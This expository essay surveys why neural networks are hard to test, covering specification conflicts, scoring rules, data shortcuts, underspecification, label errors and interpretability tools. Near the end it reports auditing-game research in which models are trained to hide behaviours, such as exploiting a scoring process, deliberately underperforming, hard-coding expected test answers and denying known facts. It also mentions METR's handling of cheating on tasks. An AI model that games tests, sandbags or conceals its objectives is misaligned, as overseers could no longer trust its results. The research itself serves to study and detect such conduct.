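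Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. Another model scored each answer on two values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly favoured). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each value and used the larger one as their measure of disagreement. If six answers scored 1 and six scored 5, for example, the disagreement would be 2, which is above their threshold of 1.5. On more than 220,000 requests, at least one pair of models disagreed significantly, and on more than 70,000 the answers diverged across most of the models.

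Different companies may want different behaviour, so this disagreement alone does not indicate a fault in any specification. Zhang and colleagues therefore also checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification, which they described as the only detailed one publicly available. Three language models graded each answer, and it failed if at least two rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

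| 1,000 requests drawn from | All five models passed | All five models failed |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 76.1% | 1.1% |
| Requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed strongly | 17.9% | 5.1% |

The researchers argue that if five models answer in different ways and all of them fail, the specification is probably at fault. In some cases they found that the specification contradicted itself, because it required models to assume that users have good intentions but also to avoid certain risks. When a request could serve either research or harm, a model broke one of these principles whether it answered or refused. The argument is not conclusive, because five models from one company may share a weakness. The requests were also designed to provoke conflicts, so the percentages do not apply to everyday use.

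The judges often disagreed as well. One flagged 48.1% of 5,000 answers, while the other two flagged 35.5% and 36.5%. On average, two judges agreed about 72% of the time, but at these rates they would agree about 52% of the time by chance. Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for this, was

(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.42

Judges can disagree about whether a model's answer complies with a written specification. In one case, a parent asked a model for a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and it supplied one. One judge found the answer compliant because it contained nothing false. Another found that leaving out well-established theories violated the requirement to be factual. Both readings were possible because the specification didn't state whether an omission counts as an inaccuracy.

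In other cases the specification was clear but left out something important. All five OpenAI models complied with the specification by refusing to explain how to make a firearm for self-defence. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. Zhang and colleagues considered these answers arguably better, but the specification gave the judges no basis for preferring them.

### The rule that turns answers into a score

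A tester also has to choose how to combine the judges' verdicts into a result. On the requests where the OpenAI models disagreed most, all five models failed in 9.7% of cases when the judges decided by majority vote. When one judge's objection was enough to fail an answer, the figure rose to 49.4%, although the answers and the specification were the same.

Scoring rules can change the result just as much when models carry out practical tasks. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR put the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. The highest estimate is more than twenty times the lowest, although METR did not consider these figures robust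 and had already warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Whether cheating should count as success depends on whether the tester wants to measure the model's ability to produce a passing result or its tendency to do the work as intended.

In programming, tests can check automatically whether a model has succeeded. SWE-bench Verified is a collection of real software problems in which a model has to change a program's code. The change counts as correct if the program then passes a set of tests. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, about 28% of the collection. At least 59.4% of these, or about 16% of the whole collection, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. For instance, a test might require a particular function name that the problem description never mentions.

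The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which is known as contamination. Contamination can raise a model's score while flawed tests lower it, so the two errors may partly cancel, by an unknown amount. OpenAI concluded that the collection was no longer useful for measuring coding ability. In July 2026 it reported that SWE-bench Pro, a similar collection, also contained tests that rejected correct solutions. The oracle failed in both collections even though the software being tested was ordinary code, which testers can run and read in full.

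### What a clear rule leaves undone

Suppose the pedestrian detector's developers have settled all such questions. The detector must answer "yes" to every image of a wheelchair user, people agree on which images those are, and the developers have fixed the failure rate they will tolerate. Testing is now easier because the tester can recognise every failure. But the tester still has to find enough images to represent the wheelchair users the car will meet.

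Each result still covers only one image. For ACAS Xu, verifiers avoided this limit by checking every input in a region. They could do this because the rules were inequalities on the five numbers that each network receives. Nobody has a comparable description of all images of wheelchair users. A clear specification therefore makes failures much easier to judge, but makes them easier to find only where a program can search the inputs the specification covers.

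## How much of the difficulty comes from data?

To measure how often the pedestrian detector misses wheelchair users, a tester needs images of wheelchair users, and the result depends on which images the tester collects. Mistakes in the training images can also cause faults in the detector's behaviour, because those images largely determine what it does. And it can be unclear whether the detector should handle some images at all, such as a night scene in which a person is barely visible.

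### Faults outside the code

In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) created faulty networks without changing any code. They trained a small network to read handwritten digits, and it was right on 98.7% of the test images. They then swapped the labels of the eights and the zeros in the training data and trained the same design again. The new network was right on only 79.5%, although a tester who read the training program would have found nothing wrong with it.

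The correctly labelled test images exposed this fault immediately. If the test labels had contained the same swap, the network would probably have scored about as well as the original.

Something similar may have happened early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when many researchers trained models to recognise the disease in chest scans. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, reviewed 61 papers on such models in detail. In 16 of them, the images of people without Covid-19 came from a public collection of pneumonia scans of children aged one to five. A model could separate these children from adults with Covid-19 by recognising a child's chest, without learning anything about the disease. This shortcut also works on test images from the same collections, but it would be useless in a hospital that scans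 mostly adults.

Giunchiglia and colleagues later stated as fact that developers had built classifiers of adults and children instead of Covid-19 detectors. In the review itself, Roberts and colleagues judged from the data that such models were likely to score too well for this reason, but they did not test each one.

Researchers showed that this kind of shortcut is possible by removing the lungs from the images and still identifying which collection an image came from, with an AUC between 0.92 and almost 1. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random image from the right group above one from the wrong group, so 0.5 is chance. They could also "diagnose" Covid-19 without the lungs, with an AUC of 0.68. Other shortcuts may be harder to notice. Hospitals often X-ray very sick patients from a different direction because these patients cannot stand, so a model might associate that direction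 with severe disease.

Papers on diagnosis from X-rays reported accuracies as high as 99%, but 47 of the 61 papers tested their models only on data from the same source as the training data. One paper used a supposedly outside collection that contained the images its developers had trained on. Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models was ready for clinical use, also citing small samples and poor documentation.

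A tester could have found the problem with the children's scans without understanding the network, either by comparing the patients' ages or by testing the model on adults with and without Covid-19. This was difficult because many papers did not mention the ages, and some public collections do not record them.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

In the chest scans, being a child was a reliable sign of not having Covid-19, so another network trained on the same images would probably have learned the same shortcut. In other cases, the training data do not determine which rule a network will learn. Two networks trained on the same data can then score equally well on the test set but behave differently on other inputs.

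Training looks for a network with a low expected loss on new examples from the same distribution as the training data. If many networks come close to the lowest possible loss, nothing in the procedure selects the one that will work best on data from a different distribution. The choice may depend on the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights and the order of the training examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this problem underspecification. The term refers to what training leaves undetermined, so the problem can occur even if the developers have written down exactly what the network should do.

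D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks to recognise objects in photographs from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 categories. The networks had the same design and training data, and differed only in their random seed. The researchers then tested them on altered versions of the test photographs, and on ObjectNet, a separate collection that shows objects in unusual settings.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
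|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Coarse pixels | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

On the coarsely pixelated images, a network one standard deviation above the average recognised about 22%, and a network one standard deviation below it recognised about 17%. A developer could not have used the ordinary test to choose between them, because the researchers found no clear correlation between a network's accuracy on ordinary photographs and its accuracy on altered ones. Larger networks with much more training data still had this problem. Their accuracy varied by 0.1 percentage points on the ordinary photographs and by 1.9 when the contrast changed.

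The same paper describes ten models for detecting an eye disease caused by diabetes. They differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. Scores vary more on smaller samples, and there were only 287 images from that camera compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but a statistical test suggested that sample size was unlikely to be the whole explanation (p = 0.007).

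Test scores can also make training runs look more different than they are. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a network 60,000 times on a standard collection of small photographs. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the test set. To check whether a developer would gain by keeping only the best runs, he split the test set into halves. The quarter of runs that scored best on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Most of the difference came from which photographs happened to be in the test set, and he estimated that the networks' true accuracy varied with a standard deviation of only about 0.03 points.

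Jordan found an exception when the test data came from a different distribution than the training data, which agrees with D'Amour and colleagues. Results on a held-out test set can therefore be a good guide to performance on new data of the same kind without revealing differences on other data.

Recent speech recognisers have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted the same recogniser six times on 460 hours of audiobook recordings, changing only the random seed. On held-out audiobook recordings, the share of words the six versions got wrong differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On Common Voice, a collection with other speakers, it differed by up to 8.57 points. The version that did best on the audiobooks did worst on Common Voice.

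A bigger test set measures these differences more precisely but does not remove them. When Ginjala and colleagues enlarged their test of different accents from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings, the statistical uncertainty of one version's result shrank ninefold, but the variation between versions hardly changed. Training data made more difference. The researchers also varied how strongly the system compresses sound, and compared how much this setting and the seed affected measures of fairness between groups of speakers. The seed mattered more in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of training data, but in only 6 with 960 hours of more varied data. More training data does not always reduce the variation, which had increased when they went from 100 to 460 hours of similar recordings.

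Some training procedures are fairly stable. *PolyPythias* (2025) compared 50 training runs of small language models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. Training generally followed a very similar course whatever the seed, though a few runs were outliers. The largest model had 410 million parameters, so the experiment is weak evidence about the much larger models that companies now sell.

Underspecification also affects comparisons between methods. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) used simulations to show that variation between seeds increases the evidence needed to claim that one medical-imaging model is better than another.

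### How many passing tests are enough?

Suppose the detector's developers want to show that it is wrong on fewer than one image in a thousand. They test n images and find no failures. If the detector's true failure rate were p, and the tests were independent, the probability of this result would be

Pr(no failures) = (1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p, they need this probability to be at most 5%. Taking logarithms gives

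n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For one failure in a thousand, the exact answer is 2,995 tests. If a single test fails, the developers need about 4,700 tests with no further failures to make the same claim.

Engineers have long used this approach, called zero-failure testing, for mechanical and electrical equipment. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) applies it to models that give one of two answers, such as the pedestrian detector. The paper also cites an argument that 14 runs may be enough to show 90% reliability with 90% confidence. The formula above would require 22, so the shorter test must rely on an additional assumption.

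The number of tests needed rises quickly as the target failure rate falls. At ten images a second, a detector that fails on one image in a thousand makes a mistake every 100 seconds on average. To make only about one mistake a day, it would have to fail on roughly one image in a million, and to show this the developers would need to test it on three million images without a failure. Labelling those images at two seconds each would take one person almost 1,700 hours.

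The formula isn't specific to neural networks. A tester who knew only the bus fare program's outputs would need just as many random tests. But a tester can read that program's code to see which ages a single test can stand for, whereas reading a network's weights doesn't show which inputs a single test can stand for.

### The tests have to match the road

The calculation is only valid for tests drawn from the operational distribution. Suppose rainy nights account for 10% of the images on the road, and the detector is wrong on 5% of those and on no others. Its failure rate in use is

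0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005

or five in a thousand. If the developers collect 3,000 images in daylight, every test will pass, and they will wrongly conclude that they have met their target of one in a thousand. A random sample of 3,000 images from the road would contain about 300 rainy nights and 15 failures.

Two careful testers can also get different accuracies for the same network. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* gives the example of a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and reports an accuracy of 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and reports 86%. In Germany there are about four cats for every three dogs, so the accuracy on a random German pet would be

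(4/7 × 95%) + (3/7 × 85%) ≈ 90.7%

Either tester could have obtained this figure without testing more images by weighting the results for cats and dogs correctly, but they would have needed to know the proportions. They also could not have corrected for an unrecorded factor that affected the system's accuracy, such as the animals' colour.

The report argues that some established testing methods are unsuitable for estimating a neural network's accuracy in use. Combinatorial testing, for example, covers combinations of features with few tests, so it might include as many yellowish dogs as black ones regardless of how common they are. This is a good way to look for unusual failures, but the share of tests that pass is not an estimate of that accuracy.

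Testers can also easily overestimate how independent their data is. At ten images a second, 3,000 consecutive video images cover only five minutes of driving, perhaps along one street with the same few pedestrians. They are much weaker evidence than 3,000 images from different journeys. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) examines this problem for software in general. If test results may be correlated, a long run without failures does not necessarily mean the software is reliable, and an assessor needs additional evidence to rule out more pessimistic explanations.

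Tests of language models often use far too few problems to rank the models reliably. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each on mathematics problems, changing only the seed that controls the randomness in the models' answers. The standard deviation of the scores ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. Variation was particularly high on two sets that had only 30 and 40 problems. In a set of 30, one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points, which can easily change a model's place in a ranking.

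### Reducing the cost of labels

Images from the place where a network will be used are often cheap to collect but expensive to label. Li and colleagues give the example of a hospital that wants to check whether a foreign company's network can recognise malignant tumours in the hospital's own patients. The hospital has plenty of scans, but it might need a biopsy to label each one correctly. Testing a trained network on data from its place of use is called operational testing, and the researchers tried to do it with fewer labels.

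If a tester labels n images at random and the true accuracy is a, the variance of the estimated accuracy is a(1 − a)/n. The tester can reduce it by dividing the images into groups with different accuracies and sampling each group in proportion to its size. Suppose the overall accuracy is 75%, but half the images belong to a group with 95% accuracy and half to one with 55%. For a single image, the variance falls from

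0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875

to the average variance within the groups:

(0.95 × 0.05 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 2 = 0.1475

The tester then needs about 21% fewer labels for the same precision. The hard part is finding suitable groups before knowing which answers are right.

Many networks output a confidence value with each answer, and Li and colleagues first used this value to form the groups. For three digit-reading networks with correct training labels, the method needed only 20% to 38% as many labels as random sampling, but for three networks trained with swapped labels, it needed about three to four times as many. A network that has learned to read eights as zeros can be very confident when it is wrong. The method therefore fails when the network is badly suited to its data, which is when the hospital most needs a test.

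The researchers' other method uses the activations of the neurons in the network's last hidden layer. They divided each neuron's range of activations into 20 sections and looked for a small sample of images whose activations fell into these sections in about the same proportions as those of the whole collection. Testers need access to the network's internals but don't need to understand what any neuron does.

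In 20 experiments with digits, photographs and steering angles, this method needed 38% to 71% as many labels as random sampling, and typically about half. The reduction was smallest for the network with 98.7% accuracy. Li and colleagues suggest using confidence values instead when accuracy is very high. But a tester can do that safely only after establishing that the network is accurate on the new data, which is the purpose of the test.

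A year later, Guerriero's *Reliability Evaluation of ML systems, the oracle problem* tried to replace manual labels altogether with a program that combined written rules, rules extracted from the training data, and a model trained to recognise the network's likely mistakes. On handwritten digits, the program underestimated the network's accuracy by 3.8 points on average, reporting a failure rate of 7.7%, about twice the true rate of 3.9%. A majority vote among three networks underestimated the failure rate, reporting 1.4% instead of about 4%.

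The comparison also gave the program an advantage it might not have in practice. Guerriero divided the test images into digits below five and digits five and above, then used this division in two of the written rules. A tester with unlabelled images would need some other way to know which group each digit belonged to. The experiment shows that automatic judgments can give a rough estimate for an easy task, but not that they can replace labels when failures are rare.

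### Wrong labels

The calculations so far assume that the labels are right. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, checked this for ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. They used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and paid people to review them. They estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong across the ten sets, and at least 6% in ImageNet.

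Errors on this scale make zero-failure testing impossible. If 3% of the labels are wrong, a sample of 3,000 images contains about 90 wrong labels, so even a perfect detector would appear to fail about 90 times. The developers would have to check every apparent failure by hand. They might also miss real failures, because when a network has learned the labellers' habitual mistakes, its wrong answers match the wrong labels and are marked correct. OpenAI's audits of the SWE-bench collections found a similar problem in tests of programming ability, where the faulty oracles were programs instead of labels.

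A written rule can sometimes reveal a wrong label without anybody looking at the image. Giunchiglia and colleagues note that even the human-supplied labels for the road-traffic videos in their experiment broke some of the rules. One rule is that a vehicle cannot be both coming towards the camera and moving away from it. The researchers find it odd that developers train a model on labels they know to be wrong and then correct its outputs. Such rules catch only contradictions, in labels as in outputs, so they cannot find a pedestrian whom the labeller missed.

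### Inputs outside the network's job

Testers can avoid the cost of collecting images by generating them, either from existing ones or with another network. But a generated image, unlike most photographs from the road, may not show anything the detector could reasonably be expected to recognise. Suppose a program gradually distorts a handwritten four until a digit-reading network outputs "nine". If people can still read the four, the network has failed. If they see a nine, the network is right and the test's expected answer is wrong. If they see only a scribble, there is no right answer, so testers learn nothing about how the network reads digits.

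Riccio and Tonella (2023), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, studied five programs that generate test inputs for three classification tasks. They called an input valid if it was recognisable as part of the task's domain, and had automatic validators and 220 human assessors judge validity. The automatic validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but some of these no longer had the label that the generator expected. The validators agreed with the human assessors in 78% of cases and performed worse on complex images than on simple ones.

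A tester therefore cannot treat the number of failures from a generator as the number of faults, or even as the number of real failures. Automatic filtering is also risky, because a validator that learns what a normal input looks like from the training images may reject an unusual but legitimate one. A detector trained on almost no images of wheelchair users might fail on them, and the validator might discard the images that would reveal this.

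Even recognisable test images can be irrelevant to a network's intended use. In D'Amour and colleagues' experiment, the average network recognised fewer than 20% of the objects when the images were pixelated at the strongest of several levels. That is a serious weakness if users will send tiny, low-quality pictures, but it may not matter for a factory camera with a fixed resolution. For a related reason, Li and colleagues refused to use generated images to estimate accuracy. They wanted to know how well a network works on real data from a particular place.

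### Is this a specification problem in disguise?

Many of these difficulties seem to arise because nobody has written down how the system will be used. A test set can be representative only of a stated use. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) gives the example of a system that recognises stop signs. Its engineers first define a "target application scope", in this case public streets in Germany, and then test the system on a representative sample of images from that scope. With 100,000 images of stop signs, the system meets the example's safety target if it misses fewer than 149. The result does not cover streets elsewhere, so the safety argument also requires an assurance that nobody will use the system outside its scope.

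Engineers of automated vehicles call such a description an operational design domain. It lists, for example, the roads, weather and times of day that a vehicle must handle. A tester who has one can decide whether a generated image of a snowstorm is a fair test. Giunchiglia and colleagues go further and argue that developers should write requirements before collecting data. In the chest-scan case, the developers could have required that the patients with and without Covid-19 be of similar ages.

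This reply is convincing for inputs at the edge of what the network is meant to handle. Developers must decide whether a detector has to work in a snowstorm, and no amount of data can settle that. The reply is weaker for the chest scans, because everybody involved knew that the models should recognise Covid-19 and not whether the patient was a child. A rule about age would have helped, but someone first had to realise that age could mislead the models in these images. The next collection might differ in the direction of the X-rays or in the text printed at the edges, and nobody can list every such difference in advance.

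A specification also cannot settle how often each condition occurs. Developers can decide that the detector must work on rainy nights, but they have to find out how many rainy nights there are. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes that engineers working on automatic trains list the features of the railway, such as types of track, signals and weather, and attach a probability to each. They would also describe which features depend on others, so that the model doesn't place skiers in a hot, dry region. A computer could then draw test cases with realistic frequencies.

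Ideally, the engineers would keep dividing situations into finer classes until the network was equally likely to fail on any two cases in the same class. The report acknowledges that this is hardly possible to do systematically, and recommends making the classes as fine as is practical. To choose the divisions, engineers would need to know which features affect the network's errors. For the pet classifier, they might think of colour and snout length, but the network may respond to something in the background that no list of animals' features would include.

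If the developers had perfect labels, a complete description of the road and a sample with exactly the right frequencies, they could estimate the detector's accuracy well, and much of the difficulty described here would disappear. But a fault that affects one image in 10,000 would still have a 74% chance of causing no failure in a random sample of 3,000. More random images would eventually expose it. To find it sooner, the developers would need some idea of which images are likely to trigger it.

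## How much of the difficulty comes from not understanding the network?

A tester who knew which images were likely to make the pedestrian detector fail could find a rare fault without labelling thousands of random images. With an ordinary program, testers can often learn which inputs are likely to fail by reading the code. The bus fare program's second line compares the age with twelve, so a tester who reads it knows to try ages close to twelve. The detector's developers can look at its weights just as easily, but they can't tell from them which images to try.

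### Having the weights without knowing the rule

Developers can print every weight of a network and record every activation, but they can do this without understanding how the network works. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research on how networks work inside, that developers design the training process but almost never understand the mechanisms that result from it. They define understanding how a network makes decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

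One of their examples is a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). The network used a Fourier transform, a mathematical technique based on waves, which few people would think to use for adding two numbers. Researchers worked this out only afterwards, although they could inspect the weights at any time.

Examining neurons one by one rarely helps, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated kinds of input. Whole layers are too coarse a unit. A program comes divided into lines and functions that a programmer chose and named, but researchers still disagree about how to divide a network into parts.

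Some testing methods need access to a network's weights or activations but don't require anyone to understand them. Reluplex uses every weight to prove that a collision-avoidance network obeys a rule, but the proof doesn't explain how the network chooses its advice. Li and colleagues roughly halved the number of labels they needed by using activations whose meaning they did not know, and neuron coverage doesn't require interpreting neurons either. So a white-box method's success isn't always evidence that understanding the network would make testing easier.

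### What a tester could do with the rule

Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish partly by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Suppose a tester has 500 photographs of anglers with their catch, and such a model recognises the fish in all of them. The tester may conclude that the model is good at recognising fish. If the tester knew that it relied partly on fingers, they would see that the 500 photographs amount to much the same test, and would try a fish in water and a hand without a fish. Developers who knew this could also trace the fault to the training photographs and would know to collect some without hands.

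Sharkey and colleagues argue that a finite set of tests cannot fully capture how a model will behave in new situations. They say that predicting this behaviour accurately without understanding the model's internals is difficult and "arguably impossible". With enough understanding, researchers might list all of a network's mechanisms and confirm that none would produce a particular dangerous behaviour, but that is a distant goal. Researchers have used this approach to prove how accurate a one-layer language model is on an artificial task, but only with great difficulty.

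### What the rule leaves open

Felderer and Ramler doubted that opacity was the main obstacle, because engineers routinely test ordinary software without reading its code. Knowing the rule a program follows also doesn't replace a specification. A tester who reads "age < 12" in the bus fare program but has never seen the notice at the stop can't tell that the line is wrong. If researchers discovered that the pedestrian detector looks for moving legs, a tester would know to try wheelchair users, but missing them is a failure only if the detector is required to detect them.

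Testers can sometimes get the same hints from the data. Somebody who looked through the fish photographs might notice all the hands. But a shortcut in the data is only a possible fault, because the network may not have learned it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes popular collections of sentence pairs used to train models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A model given only one of the two sentences could often answer correctly, but later research found that models trained on both did not necessarily rely on this shortcut. Researchers had to study the models to find out whether the fault was there.

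### Ten tests and a hidden rule

*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) measures how much tools for reading a model's internals help people predict its behaviour. The researchers trained 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter language model to follow rules they had generated. Each copy received ten facts about a car, a film or a request to an AI system, and answered yes or no. For a car, the facts included its brand, colour, price and condition. Each rule was a decision tree, a series of questions in which each answer determines the next question, and used one to four of the ten facts. A simple rule might recommend every used car and reject every new one.

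A language model acting as the auditor received a copy's answers to ten random inputs and wrote down a guess at the rule. A second language model applied the guess to 90 other inputs, and the researchers counted how often its answers matched the copy's.

This design removes two of the usual obstacles. The auditor is trying to predict the answer, so nobody has to decide whether recommending used cars is right. The 90 inputs come from the same source as the ten, so the tests are representative. The auditor still has to infer the answers to untested inputs from the tested ones, and opacity is supposed to make that inference hard.

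Zhong and colleagues also wanted to avoid a mistake they saw in other comparisons. If a model will describe its rule when asked, a tool that appears to find the rule inside the network may add nothing. So they trained some copies to give true reasons for their answers, some to give none, and some to give false reasons based on entirely different facts.

In each trial the auditor could receive the output of one tool. The simplest useful tool calculated gradients. Let Δ be the model's score for "yes" minus its score for "no", and let eₜ be the list of numbers that represents word t inside the model. The importance of the word is

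sₜ = ‖∂Δ/∂eₜ‖

A word's score is large if a small change to the word's representation would push the model strongly towards yes or no. Adding the scores of the words that describe a fact gives that fact's importance. A refined version, relevance patching, changes how the calculation passes back through the network. In one copy of the model whose rule depended only on the car's condition, relevance patching scored condition at 7.85, price at 6.82 and colour at 0.91.

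Other tools are meant to describe what the activations represent. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks activations down into features, which researchers label with phrases such as "car brands and models". Circuit tracing maps how such features influence one another and the answer.

| Evidence available | No reasons | True reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten answers only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
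| Answers and the model's stated reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Answers and gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Answers and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Answers and a sparse autoencoder | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Answers and circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the copies gave true reasons, reading those reasons worked better than any tool. When they gave no reasons or false ones, the two gradient methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and no other tool reliably helped. The 90% confidence intervals extend about 2 points either way, so the smaller gains are uncertain, but the gradient methods also did better for cars, films and requests when each was considered separately.

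The researchers used only inputs on which the copies followed their planted rules, so an auditor who knew the rule could in principle have predicted every answer. Shown ten answers without reasons, the auditor predicted 75% correctly. Not knowing the rule therefore lowered accuracy by 25 points, and the best tool recovered 4.7 points, about a fifth of the loss. When the rules used four facts, accuracy was only 57.2% without a tool and 60.8% with relevance patching, while guessing would give about 50%.

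A simple program without any access to internals did almost as well as the gradient methods. Zhong and colleagues gave it one fact the auditor lacked, that the rule was a decision tree. The program generated 200,000 candidate trees, discarded those that disagreed with the ten answers, and combined the predictions of the rest by vote. It predicted 77.1% of the answers from copies that gave no reasons and 78.5% from those that gave false ones. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, since the program also searched more systematically than a language model does, but knowing what kind of rule to expect helped about as much as the best available view of the internals.

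### Why most of the tools did not help

Zhong and colleagues examined what the tools' scores depended on. For relevance patching, whether a fact was part of the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in scores. For a tool that translates intermediate activations into words, this accounted for only 2%, while the identity of the fact accounted for 47%. That tool showed the model was processing a colour or a price, which the auditor already knew from the input, but it didn't show whether either affected the answer.

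They also proved a limit on how much any tool can add. Let D be the tested inputs and their answers, V the model's stated reasons, X a new input, Y the model's answer to it and W the tool's output. If somebody makes the best possible use of the evidence, then

gain in accuracy from W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The expression I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much W reveals about the new answer that the other evidence does not. A fair coin toss contains about 0.69 units of information. If a tool's output adds 0.005 units about the new answer, it can raise the best achievable accuracy by at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. If the tests or the stated reasons already reveal the rule, the tool can add no information, so the gain is zero. A real auditor can gain more than the limit if the tool points to something in the answers that the auditor had overlooked.

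The value of reading a network's internals depends on how many tests a tester can run. With three answers instead of ten, relevance patching improved predictions by about 10 points when the copies gave no reasons or false ones. This improvement shrank as the number of answers grew.

Relevance patching was also better at identifying which facts mattered than at predicting answers. When the copies gave no reasons, relevance patching raised the auditor's score for naming the right facts, which combines precision and recall, from 61.6% to 78.4%. A tester could use this information to choose the next input, for example by changing only the price. The auditor in the experiment was given random inputs, so the results may understate how much the tool would help a real tester.

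In other respects the task was easier than real testing, because the models were small, the rules were short, and every fact had a name. For the pedestrian detector, nobody has a list of ten named facts that could determine its answer. Zhong and colleagues argue that tools that fail on this task are unlikely to work in real testing. They also had an AI coding agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the auditor. After 78 attempts, its best version was only 1 to 2 points more accurate than relevance patching alone.

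### Searching for behaviour that a model conceals

Predicting yes or no is simpler than finding an unwanted habit in a model that can discuss anything. Researchers study this harder task with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another tries to discover it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) summarises two games with human players. In the first (Marks and colleagues, 2025), three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the process that scored its answers. In the second (Taylor and colleagues, 2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests of their abilities.

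These results show that auditors can sometimes find a concealed objective and that questioning a model may not be enough, but they don't separate the three causes. A team may succeed by studying internals, searching the training data or asking good questions, and a count of successful teams doesn't show how much each kind of evidence contributed. Researchers also can't rerun the game with the same people and different tools, because the players already know the answer.

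Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human players with an AI agent that could play repeatedly. They trained 56 versions of a 70-billion-parameter language model to have one of 14 behaviours each and not to admit to it. The behaviours included flattering users and favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

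The agent succeeded in 35.5% of its investigations with an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with the best tool. That was a black-box tool in which another language model wrote many varied prompts and collected the responses. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, it did no better than with the chat interface, so the improvement came from generating more varied tests.

White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by between 3 and 4 points on versions with stronger training against confession. One tool, which altered activations to make the model more honest, often made the model admit to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

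Sometimes the agent failed to use helpful evidence it had. One version wrote programs that passed a fixed set of tests by storing the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder found features related to the inputs and outputs of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The same tool helped the agent discover another version's bias against regulating AI in 8 of 16 attempts, compared with 1 of 16 without it, although the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 with each of two black-box tools.

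An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. White-box tools consistently helped an auditor guess the fact, but black-box techniques worked better.

Understanding the network may still be important. Zhong and colleagues object that these experiments don't limit the number of black-box queries, so an auditor can often extract the answer by asking enough questions. In their own experiment, the network's internals were most useful when tests were scarce. The results may also reflect weak tools, which provide access to the internals and some clues but fall far short of understanding. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to find than those that arise during ordinary training.

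### When an explanation can serve as a test

Lee and colleagues argue that reading a network's internals could be a way of evaluating it. Two models may give the same outputs for different reasons, and one may fail when conditions change. Their main example is the English sentence "The doctor lost a stethoscope", which a model translates into Spanish with a masculine word for "the doctor". Spanish requires a gender and the English doesn't supply one, so the translation is acceptable. But the model may have chosen the masculine because it associates doctors with men, which its developers might want to know.

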